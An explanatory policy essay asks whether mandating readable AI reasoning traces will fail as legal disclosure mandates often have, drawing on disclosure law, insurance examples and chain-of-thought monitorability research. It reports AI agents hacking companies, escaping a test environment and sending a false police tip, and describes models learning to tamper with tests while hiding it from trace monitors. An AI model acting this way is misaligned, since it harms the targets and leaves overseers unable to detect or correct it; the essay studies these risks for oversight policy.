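# Will requiring AI agents to show readable reasoning fail the way mandated disclosure has?

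## Mandated disclosure and AI reasoning traces

Mandated disclosure requires one party, the discloser, to give information to another, the reader, so that the reader can make better decisions. Lawmakers use it when one party knows much more than the other. Online sellers, for example, must show a shopper the contract terms before she clicks "I agree". Doctors must obtain informed consent before an operation by describing the possible treatments and their advantages and disadvantages. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to state the cost of a loan as an annual percentage rate, which they must all calculate in the same way.

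Some researchers and lawyers now want something similar for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little supervision. Today's agents usually write text as they work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which often shows what they are about to do and why. Under the proposals, AI companies would keep this text in language that people can follow. The matter became pressing in 2026 after events that O'Keefe and Winter (2026) describe in *Suspicious Minds*. Agents inside OpenAI worked for several days to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of OpenAI itself. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems must not be made more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise.

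Requiring AI agents to show readable reasoning would add to the many rules that produce text for somebody's benefit. Much evidence suggests that people seldom read, understand or use the text that the older rules produce.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, made the best-known argument that mandated disclosure does not work. They set it out in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2010 working paper published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2011, and then in a 2014 book. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), a short summary with the same title as the book, suggests that American lawmakers may regulate this way more often than any other, and with the least success.

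Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure mandates. They ran no experiments of their own, but surveyed other researchers' findings on the effects of such rules. They criticize the standard text that a lawmaker thinks people need in order to choose well, though they don't claim that information never helps anyone. They report that mandated disclosure has a poor record, and they also think failure is built into the method, because success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers.

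On this account, lawmakers keep adding mandates because they are easy to pass. After a scandal, lawmakers are under pressure to act, and a disclosure rule costs the treasury almost nothing, charges the party that everyone is angry with, and does not regulate prices or products. The Truth in Lending Act passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. Such rules meet little opposition because people notice the cheated borrower but not the customers who pay for the paperwork. When a mandate fails, its defenders can always conclude that it left something out, so the lists of required disclosures grow and rarely shrink.

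Disclosers then have to guess what the rule means. A doctor must tell patients whatever a reasonable person would find significant, but aspirin alone has more than twenty possible side effects, from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction. A discloser who fears a lawsuit will list everything. Others do as little as the letter of the rule allows. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used a single consent statement for all its varied procedures and handed it to patients just before the procedure began. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make care worse.

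Disclosures are often too hard to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite financial-privacy notices written for someone in the third or fourth year of college, in a country where more than 40 million adults are functionally illiterate. A single document can also overload its reader with information, and separate documents accumulate until nobody could get through them all. Ben-Shahar gives the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, which designed new mortgage forms by experiment and got good results in its tests. But the Bureau had no power over the other paperwork at a real closing, where the borrower receives its form along with at least 49 others, in a stack that easily exceeds a hundred pages.

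The thesis is still disputed. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book, holds that the best design for disclosure remains an open question. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that transparency policies can succeed if they are accurate, stay ahead of disclosers looking for loopholes, and serve ordinary citizens' needs.

Even if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about loans and surgery, their argument does not apply unchanged to AI. They write about standard text specified in advance, and they set aside disclosures meant mainly for experts, such as much of what securities law requires. A model writes a new reasoning trace for every task, and some of the likely readers are specialists or computer programs. Also, nobody drafts a trace to inform a customer.

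### How a reasoning trace arises

A language model writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of processing layers. It then adds the token to the text and runs the stack again. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers or acts.

Developers train the model mostly by repeatedly setting it problems and rewarding it when the final answer is good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody grades the trace directly in this procedure, so the reward shapes the trace only to the extent that the trace leads to better answers. A trace can therefore contain things that training would discourage in the answer, and researchers have found models writing phrases such as "Let's hack" before they cheated on a task.

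Models need the trace for hard tasks because of how they are designed. Within one run through the layers, information travels only from lower layers to upper ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of thought can follow one another. The model can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing it down as a token and reading it in on the next run, much as someone multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate sums. Korbak and colleagues call the trace a form of working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through it at some point.

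On easier tasks, the model often writes a trace it doesn't need, a habit that further training could remove. Even on hard tasks, some of the reasoning can stay in the model's internal calculations, so a trace is inherently incomplete. The accuracy of the written part is a separate question. Traces may also be becoming less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for the UK government's AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties that make agents easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

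An agent's model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web browser or a payment form. The tool returns a result, and the model can reason about it before deciding on the next step, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes for Claude models. A long task may repeat this cycle dozens of times.

People who oversee agents want to see the reasoning as well as the actions because it helps them catch trouble. They commonly use a monitor, a program (usually another AI model) that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, and flags problems. In the tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

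### Four texts from one insurance purchase

A householder might ask an agent to find her a cheaper home insurance policy with the same cover and to sign it for her. Existing products come close to this. Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes* describes an app that gathers prices and policy comparisons from several insurers inside ChatGPT, then sends the customer to the seller's website to buy. The insurer Plymouth Rock also began offering home quotes through ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (2026). The householder's agent would also complete the purchase.

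Insurance is a good test because, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe, a buyer cannot tell how good a policy is until she has a loss, when it is too late to switch. The law therefore already makes insurers disclose a lot, including, in some states, a reminder that the cost of rebuilding a house may differ from its market value. Here the agent reads those documents for the householder. That may be a relief to her, but she now depends on a different text, the record of what the agent did.

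Suppose the householder's current policy costs $1,450 a year and covers damage from backed-up drains. (The figures are imaginary.) The agent collects four quotes, and the cheapest is $1,140. The agent notes in its reasoning trace, which is several pages long, that this policy excludes backed-up drains, that adding the cover would cost another $90, and that she seems to care most about price. It decides not to add the cover.

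She will probably never see those pages. Most products instead show a trace summary, a shortened or rewritten version of the reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive from its models is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting can withhold the summary too. It sends the full reasoning alongside in encrypted form. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* understood that company's documentation to mean that developers get summaries there too, although its gpt-oss model gives full access. In the insurance case, the summary might be one line: the agent compared four quotes on price and cover and chose the best value.

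The software around the model keeps an action log, a record of every tool call. The log for this purchase lists four quote requests, two policy documents opened, an application and a signature, each with a timestamp. The log is harder for the model to distort because the model doesn't write it, but it doesn't include the reasons for these actions.

The self-report comes last. In this closing message, the agent tells the householder that her new policy is in place at $1,140 a year, which saves her $310 for similar cover.

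Of these four texts, only the trace mentions the drains. The log shows that the agent opened the terms of only two of the four policies before signing. She is most likely to see the summary and the self-report, which contain neither fact. A rule requiring "readable reasoning" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which text is required.

### Six conditions and their product

For a required text to improve a decision, six things have to go right.

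1. The rule asks for the right thing. It has to cover the reason for dropping the drain cover, and a rule about prices would miss it.
2. The text is specific. "Compared on price and cover" would fit any insurance purchase ever made.
3. The text is true. The policy must really have the gap, and the reason in the trace must be the one that led the agent to its choice.
4. Someone reads it, whether the householder herself, an auditor or a monitor.
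5. The reader judges rightly. She has to see that $90 is a small sum beside the cost of a flooded basement.
6. The reader can act, for instance by adding the cover or cancelling before the drains back up.

This list is condensed from a much longer one in Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who also describe a law that failed at several of these points, the Clery Act. It requires some 6,600 American colleges and universities to publish yearly figures on campus crime. The figures are totals rather than rates, so the reports make a large campus look worse than a small one. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and an expert who audits the reports had never found a campus that fully complied. When colleges still had to hand out printed copies, a visitor to the freshman dormitories on delivery day found trash cans full of them. Most of this comes from one magazine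 article and the details are anecdotes, so it is weak evidence about how often mandates fail. But it does show that they fail in different ways, and that fixing one problem would leave the others in place.

A little probability shows how the conditions combine. Let A stand for the rule asking for the right thing, S for the text being specific, T for its being true, R for someone reading it, J for the reader judging rightly, and U for the reader being able to use the result. The upright bar means "given that". Then:

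P(success) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(T | A, S) × P(R | A, S, T) × P(J | A, S, T, R) × P(U | A, S, T, R, J)

Each factor is the chance that one condition holds, given that all the earlier ones do, so the formula does not assume that the conditions are independent. They surely are not, since a specific text, for example, may be longer and so have fewer readers. If each of the six factors is 0.7, the chance that all the conditions hold is only about 0.12. For an even chance of success, each factor would have to be about 0.89.

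The 0.7 is an illustration, not an estimate. The product also covers only benefits that come through a reader's decision, and leaves out the possibility that a company behaves better simply because it has to write things down.

Real links will differ in strength, and a rule may fail at a single one. Suppose five links each hold 95% of the time, but the sixth is weak because only one householder in ten reads the text. The product of the six probabilities is then about 0.08, lower than if every link held 70% of the time. Making the five strong links perfect would raise it only to 0.10, while getting half of the householders to read would raise it to 0.39.

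## What a rule on readable reasoning would ask for, and for whom

A rule can ask for the right text only if its drafters know who will read it. The householder who lost her drain cover needs one sentence about drains. An official looking into two hundred complaints about the same agent needs the complete traces, and software to search them. A demand for "readable reasoning" could mean any of four kinds of rule:

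- Companies must show an agent's reasoning to its user.
- Companies must explain a decision to the person it affects, who may never have used the system.
- Companies must keep traces for auditors, investigators and regulators.
- Companies must keep their models' reasoning legible, and publish measurements of how legible it is.

Some laws that require explanations of decisions are decades old. The other three kinds of rule are mostly proposals, or laws that require something close to a trace.

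### Three gaps in the rules on training data

Lawmakers already mandate disclosure about the data used to train AI models. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI post a high-level summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the aims of such rules with the disclosures that would serve them, and finds three gaps.

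The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is for and what it requires. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to state whether its datasets include copyrighted material. Developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can get, so the answer will usually be yes, which doesn't tell her whether her book was included. She would need to submit the book and get a yes or no, which Shen and colleagues call membership access, and AB 2013 doesn't provide that. An auditor who wants to check whether the data represent the whole population has a similar problem, because he needs a large random sample and the law requires only a description.

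A disclosure duty can go largely unenforced. Food labels, which campaigners for AI transparency often take as their model, are an example. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both it and the Department of Agriculture abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The most likely route is the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while breaches of the AI Act's transparency provisions can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer may rationally prefer the small California penalty to candid disclosure, which would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue it over copyright.

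Even an adequate and truthful disclosure may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Readers may not understand the disclosure, or may have no alternative if every good model was trained on the same kind of data. Companies may also respond in ways nobody wanted. When food makers had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it, because over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

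A specification gap means that the first of the six conditions fails, so it makes sense to check each kind of rule for one before asking how well the rule would work.

### Showing reasoning to the user

Neither EU nor US law gives consumers a general right to see an agent's reasoning. The closest provision is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it covers any product that interacts with users, whether or not the law treats the system as high-risk. Its main requirements are that people be told they are dealing with an AI and that AI-generated content be labelled. Article 50 would not require the householder's agent to explain why it left out the drains.

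Professional users will get more. Articles 13 and 14 of the Act apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or price life and health insurance. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it) to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Neither article mentions reasoning traces, so a provider might comply by supplying good instructions, accuracy figures and a stop button.

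These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then the duties won't help the householder, because home insurance isn't on the list and the Act doesn't count a private person running her own errands as a deployer.

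The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) goes further and objects to showing users only a sanitised summary. It argues that this is more than a technical choice, because it determines whether the people who depend on an AI system, and the auditors who evaluate it, can interpret what it does.

A user may not need the full reasoning, though. If the rule is meant to help the householder catch a bad purchase, showing her the trace gives her several pages to read, with the gap in drain cover somewhere in the middle. A comparison of the old and new policies would serve her better, and a program could make one without access to the agent's reasoning. The only useful thing the trace adds is that the agent knew about the gap and assumed she cared more about price. She should see that assumption because only she can correct it. A rule with this purpose would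 therefore require that she be shown the important differences between the policies and any assumptions the agent made on her behalf. Requiring the full reasoning would give her much more text without guaranteeing that it included either.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Explanation rules protect people affected by someone else's decision, such as a borrower whom a bank has refused. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to send a rejected applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't just say that she fell short of a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered,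 and that a list of more than four is unlikely to help.

This standard would be demanding for a lender that let an AI agent decide, because the lender could cite a plausible reason from the agent's trace only if that reason had actually counted in the decision. But the lender doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write just "length of residence" and leave her to work out that she hadn't lived there long enough. That may be enough to expose a lender who uses forbidden factors, but if the notice is meant to help her get the next loan, there's a specification gap, because she also needs to know what would have to change, and by how much.

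The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring that. When a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects a person, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked.

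The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her right against the company's.

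This ruling matters for readable reasoning because a trace is, at best, a detailed description of the steps. A company that sent a rejected customer forty pages of an agent's working would probably fail the Court's test, even if every word were true. The trace also may not contain the comparison the Court had in mind. To learn whether another €200 of monthly income would have changed the outcome, somebody has to run the system again with the higher figure, probably several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A company could therefore produce a good explanation under the GDPR without reading the trace, and a rule requiring it to disclose the trace would not help it produce one.

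Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one way, because it also covers decisions where a person had the final say but relied on a high-risk system. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113, as amended, and Article 86 appears to fall under that date. But it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and lawmakers have postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027, so people will probably be unable to make much use of the right before then.

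Article 86 covers the AI's role but not its reasoning. That limit may be sensible, because the deployer is often a bank or an employer that rents a model from another company. As Anthropic's practice shows, the deployer may receive only a summary of the reasoning, so it may have no full trace to hand over. None of these rules would help the householder with her own agent either, because they give people rights against organisations that have made decisions about them, and her agent makes decisions on her behalf.

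### Keeping records for investigators

When something goes wrong, the reader is a professional with time and a specific question. Article 12 of the AI Act serves such readers by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. An ordinary action log could meet this requirement without recording the agent's reasons.

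California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and covers the developers of the most advanced models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, including a short and plain statement of what happened. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires a developer to keep reasoning traces or hand them over, even when the incident is a model deceiving the people monitoring it.

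O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability as well as prevention. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they list incidents at several companies in 2026. Agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside firm's test environment and hacked several companies. After such an incident, a trace could help to show why the agent acted as it did. An agent may break into a system because a person told it to, because it misunderstood the limits of its task, or because it found that breaking in was the quickest way to finish. The action log could look identical in all three cases, but different people would be to blame and the remedies would differ. With the householder's policy, a trace could help to show whether the agent merely misjudged her wishes or favoured an insurer that was paying its developer.

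In a Taiwanese opinion piece, *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀* (roughly, "When the chain of thought refuses to be read"), 張 (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that traces are becoming too unreliable to use as audit records. People should instead hold AI agents accountable by verifying what they do, without relying on their explanations. This is good advice for preventing harm, since a control that blocks a harmful action works whatever the agent's reasoning. It is less helpful afterwards, when an investigator must explain why something happened and an imperfect trace may be the best clue she has. She should not assume the trace is true, but it can still be informative.

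A rule requiring companies to keep reasoning traces would have to say whether they must keep the raw text or may keep a summary, and for how long. O'Keefe and Winter wrote in November that independent researchers had only recently discovered that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026. If OpenAI had kept its records for only six months, it might have been about to delete those from the attack.

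The rule would also have to provide for reasoning text that investigators cannot follow. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, in a report on another case of agent misconduct, printed extracts from the traces next to its own "plain-language interpretations". They presume that the originals were too hard to read. An investigator who has to rely on such interpretations is relying on the company under investigation, so a duty to keep traces is worth much less if nobody outside the company can read them.

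### Keeping models legible and publishing the measurements

Proposals of the last kind apply earlier, while companies are still designing and training their models. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why asking may not be enough. A model that reasons without human language might do the same work more cheaply. Everybody might be better off if all companies kept their models' reasoning readable, but each company fears that a rival will not.

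How strong a remedy this needs depends on how the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, which Delaney and colleagues call the monitorability tax, compares with the benefit to society. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and sketch ways of verifying compliance with each. A voluntary promise might hold if the tax is small, but a company giving up a large advantage will want proof that its competitors are doing the same. Whatever the size of the tax, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also want governments to start building the means of verification, and outside researchers to look for ways of monitoring new kinds of model in case the present kind disappears. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises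 developers to publish monitorability tests.

In another IAPS paper, Davies and Bearman work out what companies should publish. They collected 21 candidate measures and scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method exists, whether outsiders could verify it, and how easily and willingly companies would report it. In the original version, written for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, Davies and Guest asked for outside access to traces plus four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. The November version counts access as an indicator too, and adds details of the model's architecture, because a model can keep writing a trace while doing more and more of its reasoning elsewhere. (Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research have a separate proposal about architecture.) Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI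 and Google DeepMind already disclose, and gave all three the same marks.

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of traces, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether traces reflect the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
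| Detection | Share of harmful acts that get past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with traces than with actions alone | Full |

The outsiders would be evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Davies and Bearman don't ask companies to publish raw traces, since competitors could train models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information. Limited access has some precedent, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw traces from several developers under agreed terms. The published scores would have other readers too, including rival companies looking for evidence that they are not alone in accepting the tax. All these readers are much more likely to understand what they get than the borrower with her stack of mortgage forms.

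No law yet requires these five disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company writes in its framework that it monitors traces, California can enforce that commitment, but the company chooses whether to make it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

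The indicators fit their purpose better than most mandated disclosures do, though some gaps remain. Davies and Bearman chose measures partly because they were acceptable to companies, and mostly left out the causes of poor monitorability, such as training that puts pressure on the trace, because these are commercially sensitive and hard to verify. A regulator would see that legibility had fallen but not why. Davies and Bearman also let developers choose the tests, so that companies can use the best available method and have no single benchmark to game. As a result, readers can't easily compare companies. Even on uplift, where all three companies earned full marks, they use different tasks, conditions and metrics. Shen and colleagues recommend standard formats for this reason, and published scores are unlikely to reassure a competitor that can't compare them with its own.

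A more serious omission is whether the monitor is switched on. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. Davies and Bearman ask developers to report important differences between the monitor they tested and the one in use, but they set aside whether it covers all the relevant activity. A company could therefore report excellent scores on all five indicators while some of its agents ran unmonitored. A rule meant to prevent another such attack should also require companies to report the share of agent activity that the monitor covers.

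The indicators also have no minimum score that a model must meet before release. A company can comply by publishing a bad result, and the effect then depends on how other people react. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier ones. The disclosure drew considerable scrutiny, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, who pressed the company's chief executive about the model, but OpenAI still released it.

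## How disclosers adapt the text they must produce

After OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, a senator questioned its chief executive. Another company might conclude that it should word such disclosures more carefully. Anyone who must produce a text that others can inspect or sue over has the same reason to be careful.

Suppose a furniture maker must describe the risks to its business in its annual report. An engineer writes that the hinge on one model of folding chair breaks in about one of every 300 chairs sold. The company's lawyer then adds paragraphs on hurricanes, cyberattacks and changes in tax law, because an investor can sue over a risk the company left out but can hardly sue over one it mentioned needlessly. For these paragraphs she reuses last year's wording, which the regulator has already seen without objecting. She also changes the hinge sentence to "our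 products may contain defects", because a customer injured by the hinge could quote the original in court.

Each change is sensible, but together they make the report longer, more like everyone else's and less informative about chairs. The report remains true, so a rule against false statements would not prevent this. The report fails the second of the six conditions, that the text be specific.

### What happened to annual reports

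*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examines how the text of 10-Ks, the annual reports that listed companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), changed between 1996 and 2013. It covers 75,991 reports from 10,452 US companies. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and the amount of text repeated word for word within a report rose from 800 words to almost 3,300.

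Dyer and colleagues measured boilerplate by counting the words in sentences that contained a four-word phrase extremely common across all companies that year. They called a sentence sticky if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. Both kinds of text tripled, growing faster than the reports themselves. Over the whole period, the median report had 29% of its words in boilerplate sentences and 67% in sticky ones. References to particular people, places, dates and amounts became rarer. Readability improved for a while after the SEC introduced plain-English rules in 1998, but fell steadily from 2000.

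Lawsuits, a popular explanation, don't account for the growth in length. The upward trend remained when Dyer and colleagues controlled for each company's litigation risk, size, complexity and many other factors. They then used a statistical method that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the extra length: risk factors, internal controls, and the fair value of assets. All three grew sharply in the years when new rules on them took effect. Companies to which a rule was less relevant also wrote more, and their text was often especially generic.

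So the rules themselves produced much of the boilerplate, by making companies write about subjects on which they had little to say. Fear of lawsuits may still explain why they responded with stock phrases. If all companies share that fear and it stays about the same from year to year, its effect won't show up in this kind of comparison.

The study also counts phrases without measuring how useful they are. A company that still makes the same chairs in the same factory ought to repeat itself, and an analyst may find it helpful when the wording and its location stay the same. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single finding of such a high-level study. However, the study's trends all point in the same direction.

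### Warnings on everything

California's Proposition 65 gives businesses an even stronger reason to add text. The law, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Failing to warn can bring a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation per day, and private parties can sue on the public's behalf and keep a quarter of the penalty. A business that gives no warning has to be ready to prove that the exposure is too small to require one, which may take expensive testing, while adding a needless warning costs almost nothing and brings no penalty.

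Californians therefore see similar warnings in car parks, hotels and amusement parks. In 2018 a judge decided that coffee sellers had to give cancer warnings because roasting the beans produces a little acrylamide, a chemical on the state's list. The state exempted coffee the following year. These examples and incentives don't show how many warnings are needless. But a shopper who sees the warning everywhere can't use it to tell a dangerous product from one whose maker added it as a legal precaution.

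An AI developer facing similar penalties could do the same. If the law penalized developers whenever an agent failed to mention a risk, the householder's agent might list forty possible gaps in every policy it bought, and the householder could easily miss the one about the drains.

### Writing for software

Disclosers also adapt to whoever is reading. Automated downloads of US company reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Many of the programs behind these downloads help investors decide what to buy, for instance by scoring how negative a report sounds.

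In 2011, two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Investors could build the list into their software, but companies could read it too. Cao and colleagues found that after the list appeared, companies with many machine readers cut their measured negativity more than companies with few. Good business could also make a company sound more cheerful, but that wouldn't explain why the change followed the list and depended on who was reading. Managers at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on recordings, as measured by audio software.

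Cao and colleagues report that the effect was stronger at companies that needed outside funding and at companies with less to fear from lawsuits. Liability can therefore restrain disclosers as well as encourage defensive writing. A company that expects to be sued will add warnings, but it will also hesitate to make bad news sound good.

This study measured tone, so it doesn't show whether the reports became less truthful, but Cao and colleagues warn that feedback from machine readers to companies could lead to manipulation. When the test that software uses to judge a text is published, disclosers learn which words to avoid. The same could happen with a reasoning trace once its developer knows what a monitor checks for.

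### How training edits a trace

AI developers fear lawsuits, and training can make a model's reasoning traces more guarded, just as the lawyer's edits did to the engineer's sentence about the hinge.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on programming tasks and gives it one point whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent sometimes cheats by tampering with the tests, and its trace often says so. The developer dislikes these admissions and deducts a point for each. With imaginary figures, the scores look like this:

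| Kind of attempt | How often it passes | Deduction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, admitted in the trace | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, not admitted | 100% | 0 | 1 |

If a developer penalises traces that admit to cheating, the agent learns to cheat without saying so. Some cheating attempts happen to leave out the admission, those attempts score best, and training reinforces them, even if the agent has no plan to deceive. Penalising the cheating itself could fix the problem, but only where the developer can detect it without the trace.

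*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarizes 2025 experiments in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising bad reasoning in the trace led models to cheat while writing traces that looked harmless. It also lists later findings. McCarthy and colleagues penalised particular strings of text, and models learned to express the same reasoning in code. Haskins and colleagues found that training models only on documents describing a monitor was enough to make them leave their misbehaviour out of the trace. The last result is the most worrying for a rule on readable reasoning, because a public rule about monitoring would generate many documents describing monitors.

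Training can also affect the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look good may make the trace look good as well. If the people who rate answers can see the traces, their preferences can influence later training in the same way. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a reward that measures the wrong thing can also make traces harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both ordinary reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace.

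In one way, training a model to omit a sentence is worse than having a legal department delete it, because training leaves no franker draft for an investigator to demand. The engineer's draft about the hinge still exists somewhere after the lawyers edit it, but the trained model no longer writes the sentence at all.

Training can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at evading one. It improved monitorability in all three of the tested models whose traces had become less useful: one through training to write shorter traces, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces.

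This result is encouraging, but a trace can predict an action without giving the reason for it. "I will buy the $1,140 policy" would predict the householder's purchase perfectly and leave out the drains. Still, the result is a reason not to ban all training on traces. Korbak and colleagues also allow that some direct training of the trace might make models reason more safely, while making them somewhat harder to monitor.

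### Traces that developers graded by accident

Developers have also put pressure on traces by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that scores a model's attempts access to the model's traces in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred only in graphical-interface tasks, office work, and a few science and engineering problems. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have improved the model's ability to keep secrets.

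This was at least the second such accident at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guessed that a few hours of work would have uncovered the error, because someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have noticed the traces. The arithmetic supports this guess, since if 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that none of 100 random episodes contains it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of the episodes for Opus 4.6, and the same inspection would miss an error that rare about 99 times in 100.

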